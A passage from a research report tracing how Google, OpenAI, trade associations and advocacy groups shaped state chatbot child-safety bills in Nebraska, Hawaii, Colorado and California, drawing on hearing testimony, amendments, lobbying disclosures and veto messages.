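A trade association can oppose a popular bill so that its members don't have to do so under their own names. It can also be more critical of a bill than some of its members are. Google supported Hawaii's chatbot bill, while the Chamber of Progress, to which Google belongs, criticized it on privacy grounds.

The difference may reflect disagreement among the association's members. But it can also help Google, because a legislator who hears the association's objections may see Google's position as a reasonable compromise.

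Local groups such as the Northern Virginia Technology Council can speak for employers in a legislator's region. Connolly's charge that technology companies use proxy groups is hard to test from testimony alone, because a retailer may object to a bill for its own reasons, whether or not Google or OpenAI has contacted it.

### The multistate group of lawmakers

Senator James Maroney of Connecticut started the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group in 2023 because legislators in many states were writing AI bills at the same time. The group began with more than 60 legislators and had over 200, from at least 45 states, by October 2024. A bipartisan steering committee led it. Legislative staff and other state officials could also join, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

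The Future of Privacy Forum, which organized the group, gets money from corporations and foundations. Maroney later said the forum had provided only administrative support. An organizer can still have some influence if it helps choose speakers or prepares background material.

The group heard from both industry and EPIC, which co-wrote the People-First bill. Bethany Abbate of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade association, testified in January 2025 (Abbate, 2025, *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*). EPIC used its presentation to call for broad definitions without loopholes and a private right of action.

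The group alternated expert briefings with closed sessions for legislators. It planned to release draft models publicly by early January 2025 and collect feedback in online sessions, according to the legislators' open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. No member had to endorse another member's draft.

A draft bill can shape laws in other states. Maroney's 2024 AI bill failed in Connecticut, but it became the model for Colorado's AI Act that year. The act regulated AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring.

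On 25 February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum updated a page, now titled *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2024), to announce that it no longer coordinated the group. In April, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he was investigating whether the forum had used federal grants to promote AI laws in line with the Biden administration's agenda. *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) reports that Maroney told Privacy Daily the group was "on pause" and defended the forum as a nonpartisan organizer.

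### The Princeton forum and other groups from late 2025

The group resumed in a new form as the State AI Policy Forum. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the forum's first meeting on 26 September 2025. The forum covers AI in general, but legislators were using it to prepare for 2026 sessions in which companion chatbots would be a main target, according to *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs* (Miller, 2025).

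In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) describes a forum that legislators and their staff attend by invitation. A steering committee of legislators guides the choice of topics, and the center was also setting up an advisory council of academics. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The announcement describes the forum's purpose as "knowledge building rather than outcomes". It names no outside funder and does not mention model bills.

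Confidentiality lets a legislator admit, for example, to not understanding age estimation without the press reporting it. It also prevents outsiders from knowing who suggested an idea that later appears in a bill. The forum first met less than four months before the first of the six bills on conversational AI services, but neither Kshirsagar nor Miller connects the forum to the bills' wording.

Democratic legislators also share bill language in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", which Bores founded in 2025. In March 2026 it had nine members, from New York, Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado, Vermont, California and Rhode Island. Members use it to compare what lobbyists tell them because, Bores says, lobbyists were "sometimes saying different things to different people". Wording can therefore spread between states without any company's help, but the chat probably does not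 explain the six similar bills, since Colorado is the only one of those six states with a member.

Priestley and Bores also belong to a task force organized by Future Caucus, which works with young legislators. The task force has six Democrats and six Republicans, according to Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* (2025). Future Caucus' *National Task Force on State AI Policy* (2025) lists plans for confidential expert briefings, hearings open to the public and press, and a policy memo written jointly by the members.

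Companies have a more direct role in a task force led by the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah. OpenAI and Microsoft were partners in the task force when it launched in November 2025, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025). It aims to identify problems with AI in general, not only chatbots, and to develop safeguards.

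The task force does not write state laws, but attorneys general enforce most chatbot laws, so their view of what counts as a reasonable safeguard matters. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 even though it had taken part in the task force, but those of North Carolina and Utah were not among them.

### Colorado's working group

Colorado's legislators began trying to revise the state's 2024 AI Act almost as soon as it became law. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive". Governor Jared Polis's working group released a framework for replacing the act in March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News April 21 2026*, 2026), and Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

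CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Rodriguez had brought more stakeholders into the talks, but does not name them. The new law requires, among other things, that people be told when AI plays a part in important decisions about them, such as those on jobs, health care and housing. People outside the talks could compare the published framework with the final law, but they could not tell from it which participant had asked for each change.

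The working group's experience shows that companies can gain from negotiations even after a law passes, if legislators agree to reopen it. The group did not write Colorado's chatbot law, which was a separate bill.

A statute can also set a working group's membership, and groups may then fight over the seats. In March 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and EPIC led a coalition that objected to a Maryland bill creating an AI working group. The coalition said the working group would consist "almost entirely of industry and business representatives" (Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Leads Coalition Urging Inclusion of Labor, Civil Rights, and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

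### Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science

JCOTS is easier to follow than most of these groups because it is a permanent part of Virginia's legislature. Its members are seven delegates and five senators, with no company representatives. Maldonado, who defended HB 635 before the committee, was a member in 2024, according to JCOTS's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024). As a legislative agency, JCOTS does not depend on company donations the way a privately funded organizer might.

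The commission published its chatbot report in August 2026 and put the study on the JCOTS (2026) agenda for a full meeting on 5 August. The report thanks people from eight organizations for information and background. Two of the eight are trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Entertainment Software Association. The others include Mothers Against Media Addiction and Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

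The recommendations do not closely follow the industry's wishes. Companies usually want exemptions for particular uses, such as customer service. JCOTS suggests exempting chatbots that have passed a risk assessment or have built-in limits, such as no memory of earlier conversations. It also recommends break reminders every two hours for all users, and default settings that limit flattery and block romantic conversations.

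The report's enforcement options, though, are closer to what the industry asked for. They include civil penalties from the attorney general's office but no private right of action, although the Senate bill JCOTS studied had one. The report does not say whether the trade associations influenced this choice. It offers policy options rather than bill text, so Virginia's legislators will still need someone to draft the clauses if they return to the subject in 2027.

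### Allying with an advocacy group

An advocacy group can give a company's proposal credibility with parents and legislators. In return, the group may get concessions and a better chance of getting some of its own ideas into law. The main example in chatbot policy is OpenAI's joint ballot measure with Common Sense Media. According to the California Assembly, other child safety and civil society groups criticized both the measure's content and the decision to bypass the legislature.

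Such alliances can divide a coalition. If one well-known group accepts a compromise, legislators may find it easier to dismiss the groups that still want more. But the compromise may still protect children better than no law, so the alliance alone is little evidence that the company has weakened the rules.

### Lobbying and election spending

By March 2026, companies were sending lobbyists to state capitols at "unprecedented rates", according to Axios. Super PACs that want lighter AI regulation were also spending record amounts against state candidates who supported tougher rules. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Axios gives no totals for lobbying or super PAC spending.

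Bores and Scott Wiener, a California state senator in the group chat, were both running for Congress at the time. Election spending can affect a bill's wording only indirectly, by helping to defeat a sponsor or by making other legislators more cautious about rejecting an amendment.

Totals for AI super PACs would not show how much money went toward chatbot laws. A donor may care more about copyright, data centers or rules for the most powerful models, and a super PAC's advertisements may not mention AI. Bores, for example, is best known for the RAISE Act, which is not a chatbot law.

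Lobbying totals don't show how much a company spent on each bill. Suppose Google reports $300,000 of lobbying in one state over three months and lists 15 bills, one of them on chatbots. Dividing the money equally would give $20,000 per bill, but the chatbot bill might have taken most of the lobbyists' time or almost none of it. A trade association's report is even harder to interpret because it combines money from many companies that may want different things.

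Spending figures also don't capture all of the lobbying effort. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes a "lobbying blitz" in Sacramento during the 2025 debate over the state's two main chatbot bills. LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) reports that technology groups preferred SB 243 to the more sweeping AB 1064. Backing the milder bill may cost a company no more than opposing both, but it gives legislators who want to act a bill to vote for.

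### What disclosure rules reveal

States require lobbyists to register and name their clients, and they generally require reports on money as well. Colorado's lobbyists must also state whether they support, oppose or are monitoring a bill. California's reports list the bills a client lobbied on and the total it paid, but not its position on each bill. Testimony and public comments can show some of the positions that reports omit, as they did for HB 635.

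These records can therefore show that a company paid a lobbyist, worked on a particular bill and supported it, but usually not who wrote a given sentence in the bill. A lobbyist can email replacement text to a sponsor, who passes it to the legislature's lawyers, and the amendment then appears under the sponsor's name. The lobbying report would look the same if the lobbyist had asked for a change in general terms and the lawyers had written the text.

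California's committee reports also name a bill's outside sponsor, such as Common Sense Media for AB 1064. But that label covers only the original proposal, so a company that later persuades the bill's author to add an exemption does not become a sponsor.

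## What did Google do in Nebraska, Hawaii and Colorado?

In February 2026 Google publicly supported chatbot bills in Nebraska and Hawaii, and asked for eight changes to Hawaii's bill. Hawaii's legislature refused several of them. Nebraska's bill already met most of the eight requests when Senator Eliot Bostar introduced it, so if Google influenced that wording, it did so before the public record begins. There is much less evidence of what Google did in Colorado, where legislators rewrote their bill twice.

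### The Nebraska hearing

Bostar presented LB 1185 on 9 February to the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee, on which he sits. Senator Brad von Gillern had just received a letter from the trade association TechNet. He asked Bostar who TechNet was and "did they bring you the bill?"

In the Nebraska Legislature's transcript *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026), Bostar answered that the bill began with "my own interest in the subject" after some troubling incidents. He said he then looked for suitable wording with the industry and people who "work around the industry". He did not say whether TechNet had supplied any of the text, and nobody asked again.

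Bostar also handed out an amendment, AM2027, which he said came from his office's work "with industry and other stakeholders". He described it only in general terms, saying it made several targeted changes to clarify operators' duties and fit the bill to its intended scope without weakening the safeguards.

AM2027 never became part of the bill under that number. FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* (2026) lists a different amendment, AM2094, which the committee drew up two days after the hearing. AM2094 may contain some or all of Bostar's changes, but it may also include changes made in response to testimony.

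AM2094, printed in the Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1185* (2026), fits on one page. It includes the customer service exemption, changes "shall" to "may" in the attorney general's enforcement duty, and widens the definition of an operator. The other edits change only a word or two each.

Emily Allen had asked at the hearing for simple retail support bots to be treated differently. She runs Tech Nebraska, an industry association within the state chamber of commerce. Five weeks later CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, proposed a customer service exemption to Hawaii's legislators in almost the same words as Nebraska's. Neither group necessarily wrote the wording, since New York's 2025 companion chatbot law has a very similar exclusion.

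The clauses critics object to most (the embedded-feature exemption, the bar on private suits and the knowledge standard) were in LB 1185 from the start, so any company that helped write them must have done so before the bill became public.

### Who supported Nebraska's bill

Google's lobbyist, Tim Hruza, read parts of a letter from Kate Charlet, who could not attend. Google liked the bill's limits on sexual content and on romantic or sentient personas for minors, its disclosure rules, its ban on manipulative rewards and its tools for parents. Hruza added that Google already refers users who mention suicide to crisis services, and that the bill would hold every company to a high standard. If so, Google would have to change little to comply, and children using a less careful company's chatbot might be safer.

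Hruza also thanked Bostar for "the conversations we've had since its introduction", and told Senator Bob Hallstrom that they had been face to face. Google was therefore in contact with the sponsor after 21 January, but the exchange doesn't show whether they had talked earlier.

Allen and Jennifer Creager of the Greater Omaha Chamber both praised the lack of a private right of action and the protection for companies that develop AI models, but Creager said the penalties gave some of her members "slight pause". Twelve days later, the chamber's president publicly backed the bill in *Support Nebraska Business with LB 1185* (Mello, 2026), calling it "a practical, light-touch framework" that would encourage investment.

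CCIA, a national trade association, soon cited that editorial in its *Comments on Nebraska LB 1083 Oppose* (2026), which argue against a different AI bill. That bill would have required the largest developers and chatbot providers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Tech Nebraska also opposed it, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* (2026).

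The Tech Oversight Project alleges that technology companies use local groups as proxies. This record is equally consistent with that allegation and with Nebraska businesses preferring the lighter bill for their own reasons.

Advocates helped write bills in Nebraska as well. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit, told the committee he had worked with Senators Storer and Bosn to develop LB 1083. The state attorney general's office and the local chapter of Mothers Against Media Addiction also spoke for the bill. No child safety group spoke on LB 1185.

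The only supporter of LB 1185 without a business connection was Mary Pipher, a clinical psychologist who had not known the bill was on the agenda. She told the senators that a chatbot cannot be a therapist, and that children who use one that way may think they are getting help when they are not.

Nobody testified as an opponent, but Sean Owings, who registered as neutral, objected to a projected cost of $711,000 a year and to the exemption for internal tools. He said the exemption would let banks and state agencies hide how they make decisions. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists him as a supporter, so official summaries of testimony can mislead. The committee also received twelve letters in favor, one against and one neutral.

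All eight committee members voted for the amended bill. The committee sent it to the full legislature a month before Transformer reported, in March, that it seemed set to die in committee. On 24 March, senators voted 34-0 for Senator Mike Jacobson's amendment adding the chatbot bill to LB 525, the governor's farm-data bill, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy bill amended to include AI protections, advanced*.

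LB 525 passed on 10 April with the votes of all 49 members of Nebraska's legislature (FastDemocracy, *LB 525*, 2026). Its chatbot section follows LB 1185 as amended by AM2094, with an added sentence about where the penalty money goes.

### Google's requests in Hawaii

The day after the Nebraska hearing, Nahelani Parsons submitted written testimony for Google to two Hawaii Senate committees. The testimony is in the committee file that begins with *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Parsons supported SB 3001 for the same four reasons Google gave in Nebraska, then listed the eight changes. The table compares five of the changes with Hawaii's final act and Nebraska's bill as Bostar introduced it.

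| Google's request in Hawaii | Hawaii's final act | Nebraska's bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Notices every three hours instead of every hour | Hourly, unless the operator shows a permanent disclaimer | Every three hours, or a permanent disclaimer |
| No duties towards people without an account | A "user" is someone with an account or profile | Protections for minors cover account holders only |
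| No coverage of systems "integrated into" other apps | Covers only AI companions, including those inside other apps | Exempts features of other software |
| No clause that could allow private suits | No private suits | No private suits |
| A year to prepare | In force on signature | Duties begin on 1 July 2027 |

Google's clearest success was over whether SB 3001 should cover people who use a chatbot without logging in. The bill originally covered these guest users, but Google argued that companies could meet its requirements only for users who had logged in. That argument is reasonable for parental controls, which require an account.

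The argument is weak when applied to suicide, because a chatbot can give a hotline number to anyone who types a message. Google testified that its crisis protocol applies "regardless of age" and did not mention needing an account. The final definition may still exclude guests from the law's crisis protocol.

Google had a better argument about chatbots inside other products. It pointed out that Google Maps uses generative AI to suggest places and that Gemini can summarize a long file in Google Docs. Neither feature has much to do with lonely teenagers. But deleting the words "integrated into" from the bill would also have made it easier to exclude a companion character inside a messaging app. The Senate kept the words, and CTIA quoted them in a mid-March letter on the bill.

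Google also asked for subsection (f) to be deleted, saying it amounted to a private right of action. The Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs wanted (f) to treat every violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, so that the department could enforce the law alongside the attorney general. The Senate made the change the department wanted. The final act also treats violations this way but bars private suits, which resolved Google's objection without the deletion.

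Google asked Hawaii for notices every three hours and a year to prepare, but both requests failed. It had said the three-hour interval was consistent with the laws of California and New York, and warned of an "unworkable patchwork" if every state set its own. The final negotiators made the act effective on approval, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 CD1 CCR95 26* (2026).

### Why Hawaii dropped its limits on romance and sentience

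The largest loss of protection for minors came from another source, Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez. As introduced, SB 3001 required reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be sentient, simulating emotional dependence or making romantic innuendos to minors. In February Lopez recommended deleting these limits. Her department warned that a court might find them too vague or see them as restrictions on the content of speech.

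The department suggested a narrower rule that a chatbot must not pass as human when a user is seeking help in a crisis. It also proposed defining "sexually objectify" as making sexual comments about the user's body or appearance. The final act contains the crisis rule and nearly the same definition, but lacks the broader limits.

Google had not asked for that deletion. It praised the limits on "romantic or sentient personas" in its February testimony and again in its testimony of 4 March, but it did not ask legislators to keep them in either list of requested amendments.

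The Young People's Alliance, which organizes students, opposed SB 3001 partly because the bill no longer included these limits. Its cofounder, Mick Tobin, wrote that a chatbot could still tell a child, "I feel things deeply, just like you do." His testimony is in the House committee file that opens with a letter from the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026).

Tobin wanted legislators to copy the section on minors from another bill, HB 1782. That section restricted techniques that foster emotional dependence and suggestions that a chatbot could have a romantic relationship with a minor. According to Tobin, a House committee had already accepted the attorney general's edits to it on 5 March. Because the attorney general's office had helped revise these limits, the constitutional worry is a weaker explanation for why legislators left them out.

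The alliance got a ban on outputs that discourage minors from ending a conversation, which is similar to HB 1782's proposed restriction on pressure to keep interacting. Hawaii's act does not include the private right of action it wanted or its preferred knowledge standard, under which duties would apply when a company "should reasonably know" that a user is a minor.

### Advertising and liability

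By March Google had only two requests left, both new. It made them in its testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which is in the file that opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026).

One concerned advertising. The bill now barred companies from using minors' personal data for targeted ads, and Google asked for a definition of "targeted ads" that left out ads based on a user's activity on the company's own sites and apps or on the current session.

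Under Google's definition, it would not count as targeted advertising if Gemini showed a 14-year-old a shoe ad because they had watched videos about running shoes on YouTube, which Google owns. A company with only one app would gain much less from the same wording. The effect of Google's own 2025 proposal to ban personalized ads aimed at minors also depends on definitions like this one.

The other request was to reword the clause that protects AI model developers when another company's chatbot breaks the law. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds AI tools for other businesses, had opposed the bill in February, arguing that liability should fall on the model's developer because a company building on a model from Google or OpenAI cannot guarantee how the model will behave.

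The bill mostly required reasonable measures, and an operator can add its own filters and choose which model to use, though Aidgentic was right that no operator can guarantee perfect behavior. The final act keeps the protection for developers but does not include Google's new wording.

The next version of the bill extended the data rules to users of all ages, as the consumer affairs department had asked. The trade association TechNet wrote to the House committee of its "concerns" and wanted to limit the bill to disclosure and safety protocols. NetChoice, another trade association, opposed the bill, arguing that the advertising ban would remove revenue that pays for free services and would hurt small companies most. It also warned that public reports on safety systems would give bad actors "a roadmap" for evading them.

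CCIA opposed Hawaii's SB 3001 on 1 April in its *Comments on HI SB 3001* (2026). Google was the only company named as a supporter in two Senate committee reports, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* and *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078*.

The Transparency Coalition supported the bill but asked for two changes that would have made it stricter. Its cofounder, Jai Jaisimha, wanted to remove the exemption for chatbots inside other applications, which he said would cover Gemini and Meta AI. He overstated how well the exemption fits Gemini's own app. He also wanted the bill to allow private lawsuits, saying that technology companies had been neutral on them in California, Oregon and Washington. Google was not neutral in Hawaii, where it objected to subsection (f).

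### From conversational services to AI companions

The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD3* (2026), the last House version, still regulated "conversational artificial intelligence services". The conference committee then switched to the narrower term "AI companion". This was the most valuable change to the bill for Google, because Gemini mainly answers questions and helps with tasks. Google's written testimony had not asked for it.

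Several others had asked for something similar. CTIA wanted the bill to focus on chatbots likely to discuss harmful topics with children. NetChoice called it disproportionate to apply the same rules to tutoring tools and companion chatbots. The Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, also wanted a separate definition of AI companion systems, but it wanted to keep a definition of conversational AI services as well. The conference committee adopted a companion definition, as the Alliance had asked, but narrowed the law by dropping the broader one.

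The conference report gives no reason for the change that would identify a company or group behind it. The committee may have wanted to avoid regulating customer service bots or to remove the contradiction over chatbots inside other apps. The statement of purpose in the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 CD1* (2026) still refers to protection from "conversational and companion-style" systems, although the definition now covers only companions. The legislature gave the bill final approval on 6 May, according to Hawai'i Free Press' *SB3001* (2026).

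### Colorado's two rewrites

Colorado's HB26-1263 began with most of the same text as Nebraska's bill but changed much more. The House made it stricter, and the Senate then loosened some clauses while the penalties rose again.

| Clause | Introduced, 19 February | Passed by the House | Senate version and final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots inside other software | Exempt | No exemption | Exempt, unless designed for companionship or part of a social media platform |
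| Voice assistants | Exempt | Exempt only if unable to produce explicit content or maintain dialogue about suicide | Exempt only if unable to produce explicit content or encourage such dialogue |
| Preventing sexual content for minors | "Reasonable" measures | "Technically feasible" measures | "Technically feasible" measures |
| Penalty per violation | $1,000 | $5,000 for each prohibited output | $20,000, according to Healthier Colorado |

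The first two entries in the last column come from the Senate committee's text of 5 May, which the Senate later amended again.

Transformer reported in March that industry supported Colorado's bill and advocates opposed it. The bill still had the broad exemptions then. An anonymous source told Transformer that amendments to remove them might be under discussion, and the House later removed the exemption for chatbots inside other software.

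The AI Law Wiki lists the votes on Colorado's bill as 10-3 in committee and 40-24 on the House floor. The margin was comfortable, but the bill was far more contested than Nebraska's.

Healthier Colorado campaigned for the bill and called the result the country's strongest law on child safety and conversational AI. The law's duty to estimate users' ages and its high penalties support that claim.

It was easier to defend in May, before California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B. Colorado's law may still be better for a parent who mainly wants companies to check ages.

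Colorado's final law also addresses much of advocates' March criticism of broad exemptions and weak knowledge standards, but not their complaint about relying on attorneys general.

Colorado's law matches only some of what Google requested in Hawaii. It requires notices every three hours, as Google preferred, and restores a limited exemption for chatbots inside other software. But its duties also protect people without accounts, which Google had called unworkable. The draft rules on estimating ages would go much further than anything Google proposed.

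None of this shows what Google asked for in Colorado. Transformer does not list Colorado among the states where the company voiced support. The Tech Oversight Project alleged that lobbyists supply complete bills, but its allegation was not specific to HB26-1263. Even if a company wrote the 19 February version, legislators rewrote the bill's most disputed clauses before it became law.

### Arizona, Idaho and Georgia

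Google also supported Arizona's HB 2311, according to Transformer, but the governor's veto meant that its support brought no law.

Transformer reports no position from Google on the Idaho or Georgia bills. Idaho still enacted a law close to the shared text. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), Georgia's Senate had already removed the embedded-feature exemption and the penalty cap when the House passed the bill on 25 March. So Google's known support does not reliably indicate which states kept the original wording.

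### Did Google write the shared text?

The Nebraska and Hawaii records confirm Transformer's reporting that Google supported those two bills. They also give some new evidence about where the six bills' shared wording came from.

Google plainly preferred the text of Nebraska's bill to that of Hawaii's. Three of its requests in Hawaii would have removed differences between the two. Nebraska's bill already had three-hour notices, protections for minors that depended on an account, and no wording that extended it to integrated systems. Google's proposed clause on parental tools also uses Nebraska's phrase "as appropriate based on relevant risks", although Hawaii's bill may already have contained it.

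Google could have made these requests because it had written the shared text and a state departed from it, because it had approved a trade association's draft, or because it had read both bills and preferred Nebraska's. Its stated reason for three-hour notices, consistency with California and New York, doesn't depend on there being a model bill.

The clause protecting model developers is some evidence that Google did not write all of the shared text. Google asked Hawaii to change the clause in March, which it would have had less reason to do if it had written the clause a few months earlier, though lawyers often revise their own drafts. The shared text also covers Google's stand-alone Gemini app, which a company drafting purely in its own interest would probably have tried to exclude.

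A one-word edit connects Nebraska and Hawaii more directly. On 11 February, Nebraska's committee changed "an artificial intelligence system" in the developer clause to "a conversational artificial intelligence system". Three weeks later, Google asked Hawaii to add "conversational" in the same place. Google may have requested the edit in Nebraska first, or it may have seen the amendment there and taken the idea to Hawaii. Either way, it was working on single clauses in several states at once, much as Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress had described.

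## How did California's chatbot bills change under lobbying?

In September 2025, California's legislature passed two chatbot bills that technology trade associations had opposed. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, mainly required notices and a crisis protocol. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless the chatbots passed a safety test. Legislators narrowed both bills before passing them, and on 13 October Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. The dispute then moved to a proposed ballot measure and then to SB 1119, which OpenAI supported and Newsom signed in September 2026.

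### What SB 243 lost

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 8 April, lists four supporters of the bill: Common Sense Media, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, a psychiatrists' association and the National AI Youth Council. The four listed opponents were the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group.

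| Clause | Text of 28 March 2025 | Signed law | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable rewards and pressure to keep chatting | Reasonable steps to prevent both, for all users | No rule | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every three hours, for all users | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | TechNet, California Chamber of Commerce |
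| Third-party audits | Regular | None | TechNet and other industry groups |
| Exempt chatbots | Customer service only | Also workplace tools, video game characters and smart speakers | Industry representatives, for games and speakers |
| Annual report | How often users showed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised suicide itself | Number of crisis referrals, and the operator's protocols | Nobody on record |
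| Private suits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Same | American Innovators Network |

California dropped the rewards clause at some point between the April hearing and the September vote. The pediatricians had singled it out for praise, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that it restricted speech and that the state had no good reason to stop adults from using chatbots that offer such rewards. Limiting the clause to minors, as the six bills on conversational AI services did a few months later, would have answered part of that objection.

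The narrower notice requirement is closer to what the industry wanted. TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and their allies had told the committee that general-purpose AI models should not have to remind people periodically that they are not talking to a human. The signed law does not require ChatGPT to give adults these reminders, however long they use it.

Lawmakers removed the audits in the last weeks before the vote. TechNet later wrote that they did so after the industry explained the cost and the risk of exposing confidential information. As a trade association, TechNet has an interest in claiming such a victory, but its opponents gave a similar account. The Tech Oversight Project complained at the time that the latest amendments had scrapped the audits, delayed some requirements and added "industry-friendly exemptions", according to Tech Policy Press.

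The change to the annual report got less attention. The report now counts referrals instead of how often a chatbot brought up suicide. This makes it less informative about the product, because the number of referrals depends heavily on who uses the chatbot.

Days before the final vote, the Tech Oversight Project, Common Sense Media and the pediatricians withdrew their support for the bill. Mothers Against Media Addiction also stopped supporting it. The pediatricians wanted the audits back and warned that the weakened bill might give parents false confidence and set a bad precedent for other states.

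CCIA had opposed SB 243, but said after the changes that the bill would protect children without "creating an overbroad ban on AI products", as CalMatters reported. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, called the bill "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet still had concerns. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills. It said small companies would struggle to handle the lawsuits that SB 243 allowed.

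Both industry groups and the governor's office shaped the text. Two people briefed on the talks told Tech Policy Press that Padilla's office had worked out the recent amendments with the governor's office. Padilla confirmed this and said that a bill protects nobody unless the governor signs it. Newsom had vetoed a major AI safety bill, SB 1047, the year before. Some of the cuts may therefore reflect what Padilla thought Newsom would accept, and the public record doesn't show how much lobbyists had influenced Newsom's view.

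### AB 1064 and the case against it

Bauer-Kahan's bill was originally much broader than a chatbot law. It would have created a standards board to sort AI products for children by risk. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), it would also have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots, social scoring and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to get a parent's written consent before training a model on a child's data.

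The Assembly passed the bill 59-12 on 2 June 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11-1 on 15 July and the Appropriations Committee 5-2 on 29 August, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025). That document lists the bill's author as its source, but Common Sense Media calls itself the sponsor, and a later Assembly analysis also lists it as the sponsor.

On 5 September the Senate narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the amendments removed provisions "that raised opposition concerns". The bill still banned offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or having sexually explicit conversations. Opponents continued to oppose the bill after winning these large concessions.

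Kovacevich's main objection was that the definition of a companion chatbot would cover nearly every AI tool, including educational ones. But he praised SB 243, whose definition also covers general-purpose assistants, as TechNet later complained. Companies can accept a broad definition when the law only requires a notice and a crisis protocol, but it is a much more serious problem when they would lose every user under 18.

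CCIA's Aodhan Downey objected to vague standards. One listed harm was putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy, and Downey expected many lawsuits over what that meant. This argument is stronger, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a supportive reply to an unhappy teenager violated the law.

The public campaign focused on schools. Over three months, the American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 Facebook and Instagram ads about California politics. More than two dozen of them opposed AB 1064, which the group said would "hurt classrooms". TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against the bill.

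In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, while CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Common Sense Media reported about $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The four industry groups together spent about five times as much as the two advocacy groups, though all these totals include lobbying on other bills.

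Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The filings for those four groups total only about half a million dollars, but they exclude the summer, when lobbying probably peaked, and any direct spending by Google, Meta or OpenAI. Bauer-Kahan said she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

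### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom wrote that he supported the bill's goal but that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products (Newsday, 2025). His reason closely resembles the industry's argument and is also a fair reading of the bill's text.

Suppose a company tests a homework chatbot in 100,000 conversations, and in three of them the chatbot sends a sexual reply to a test account set up as a 14-year-old's. The company can now foresee that this will occasionally happen, so AB 1064 would arguably have required it to block minors, however good its filters were. A law that requires "reasonable measures" would let the company keep serving minors if its precautions were reasonable.

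Bauer-Kahan answered that companies should make a chatbot safe by design before they release it to children. Whether that is too much to ask depends on what children would lose if companies banned them instead. A ban on minors may be a good result for an app that offers flirtatious characters, and Character.AI announced one itself about two weeks after the veto. Students would lose more if they could no longer use a general-purpose assistant for algebra.

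New York's S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may test Newsom's fear about AB 1064. Two California advocacy groups say S9051B builds on AB 1064's language. If large assistants stop serving New York teenagers, his fear will look justified.

The veto left the advocates with SB 243, a signed bill they no longer wanted. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* (2025). Within about a day of the veto, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults. In *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accused the company of putting usage ahead of safety. The feature was for adults only, so the danger to children depended on how well OpenAI could tell who was an adult.

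Newsom promised in his veto message to work on another bill the next year. By 1 December he was under growing pressure to keep that promise, and Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce AB 1064, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots' Child Safety* (2025).

### The ballot measure

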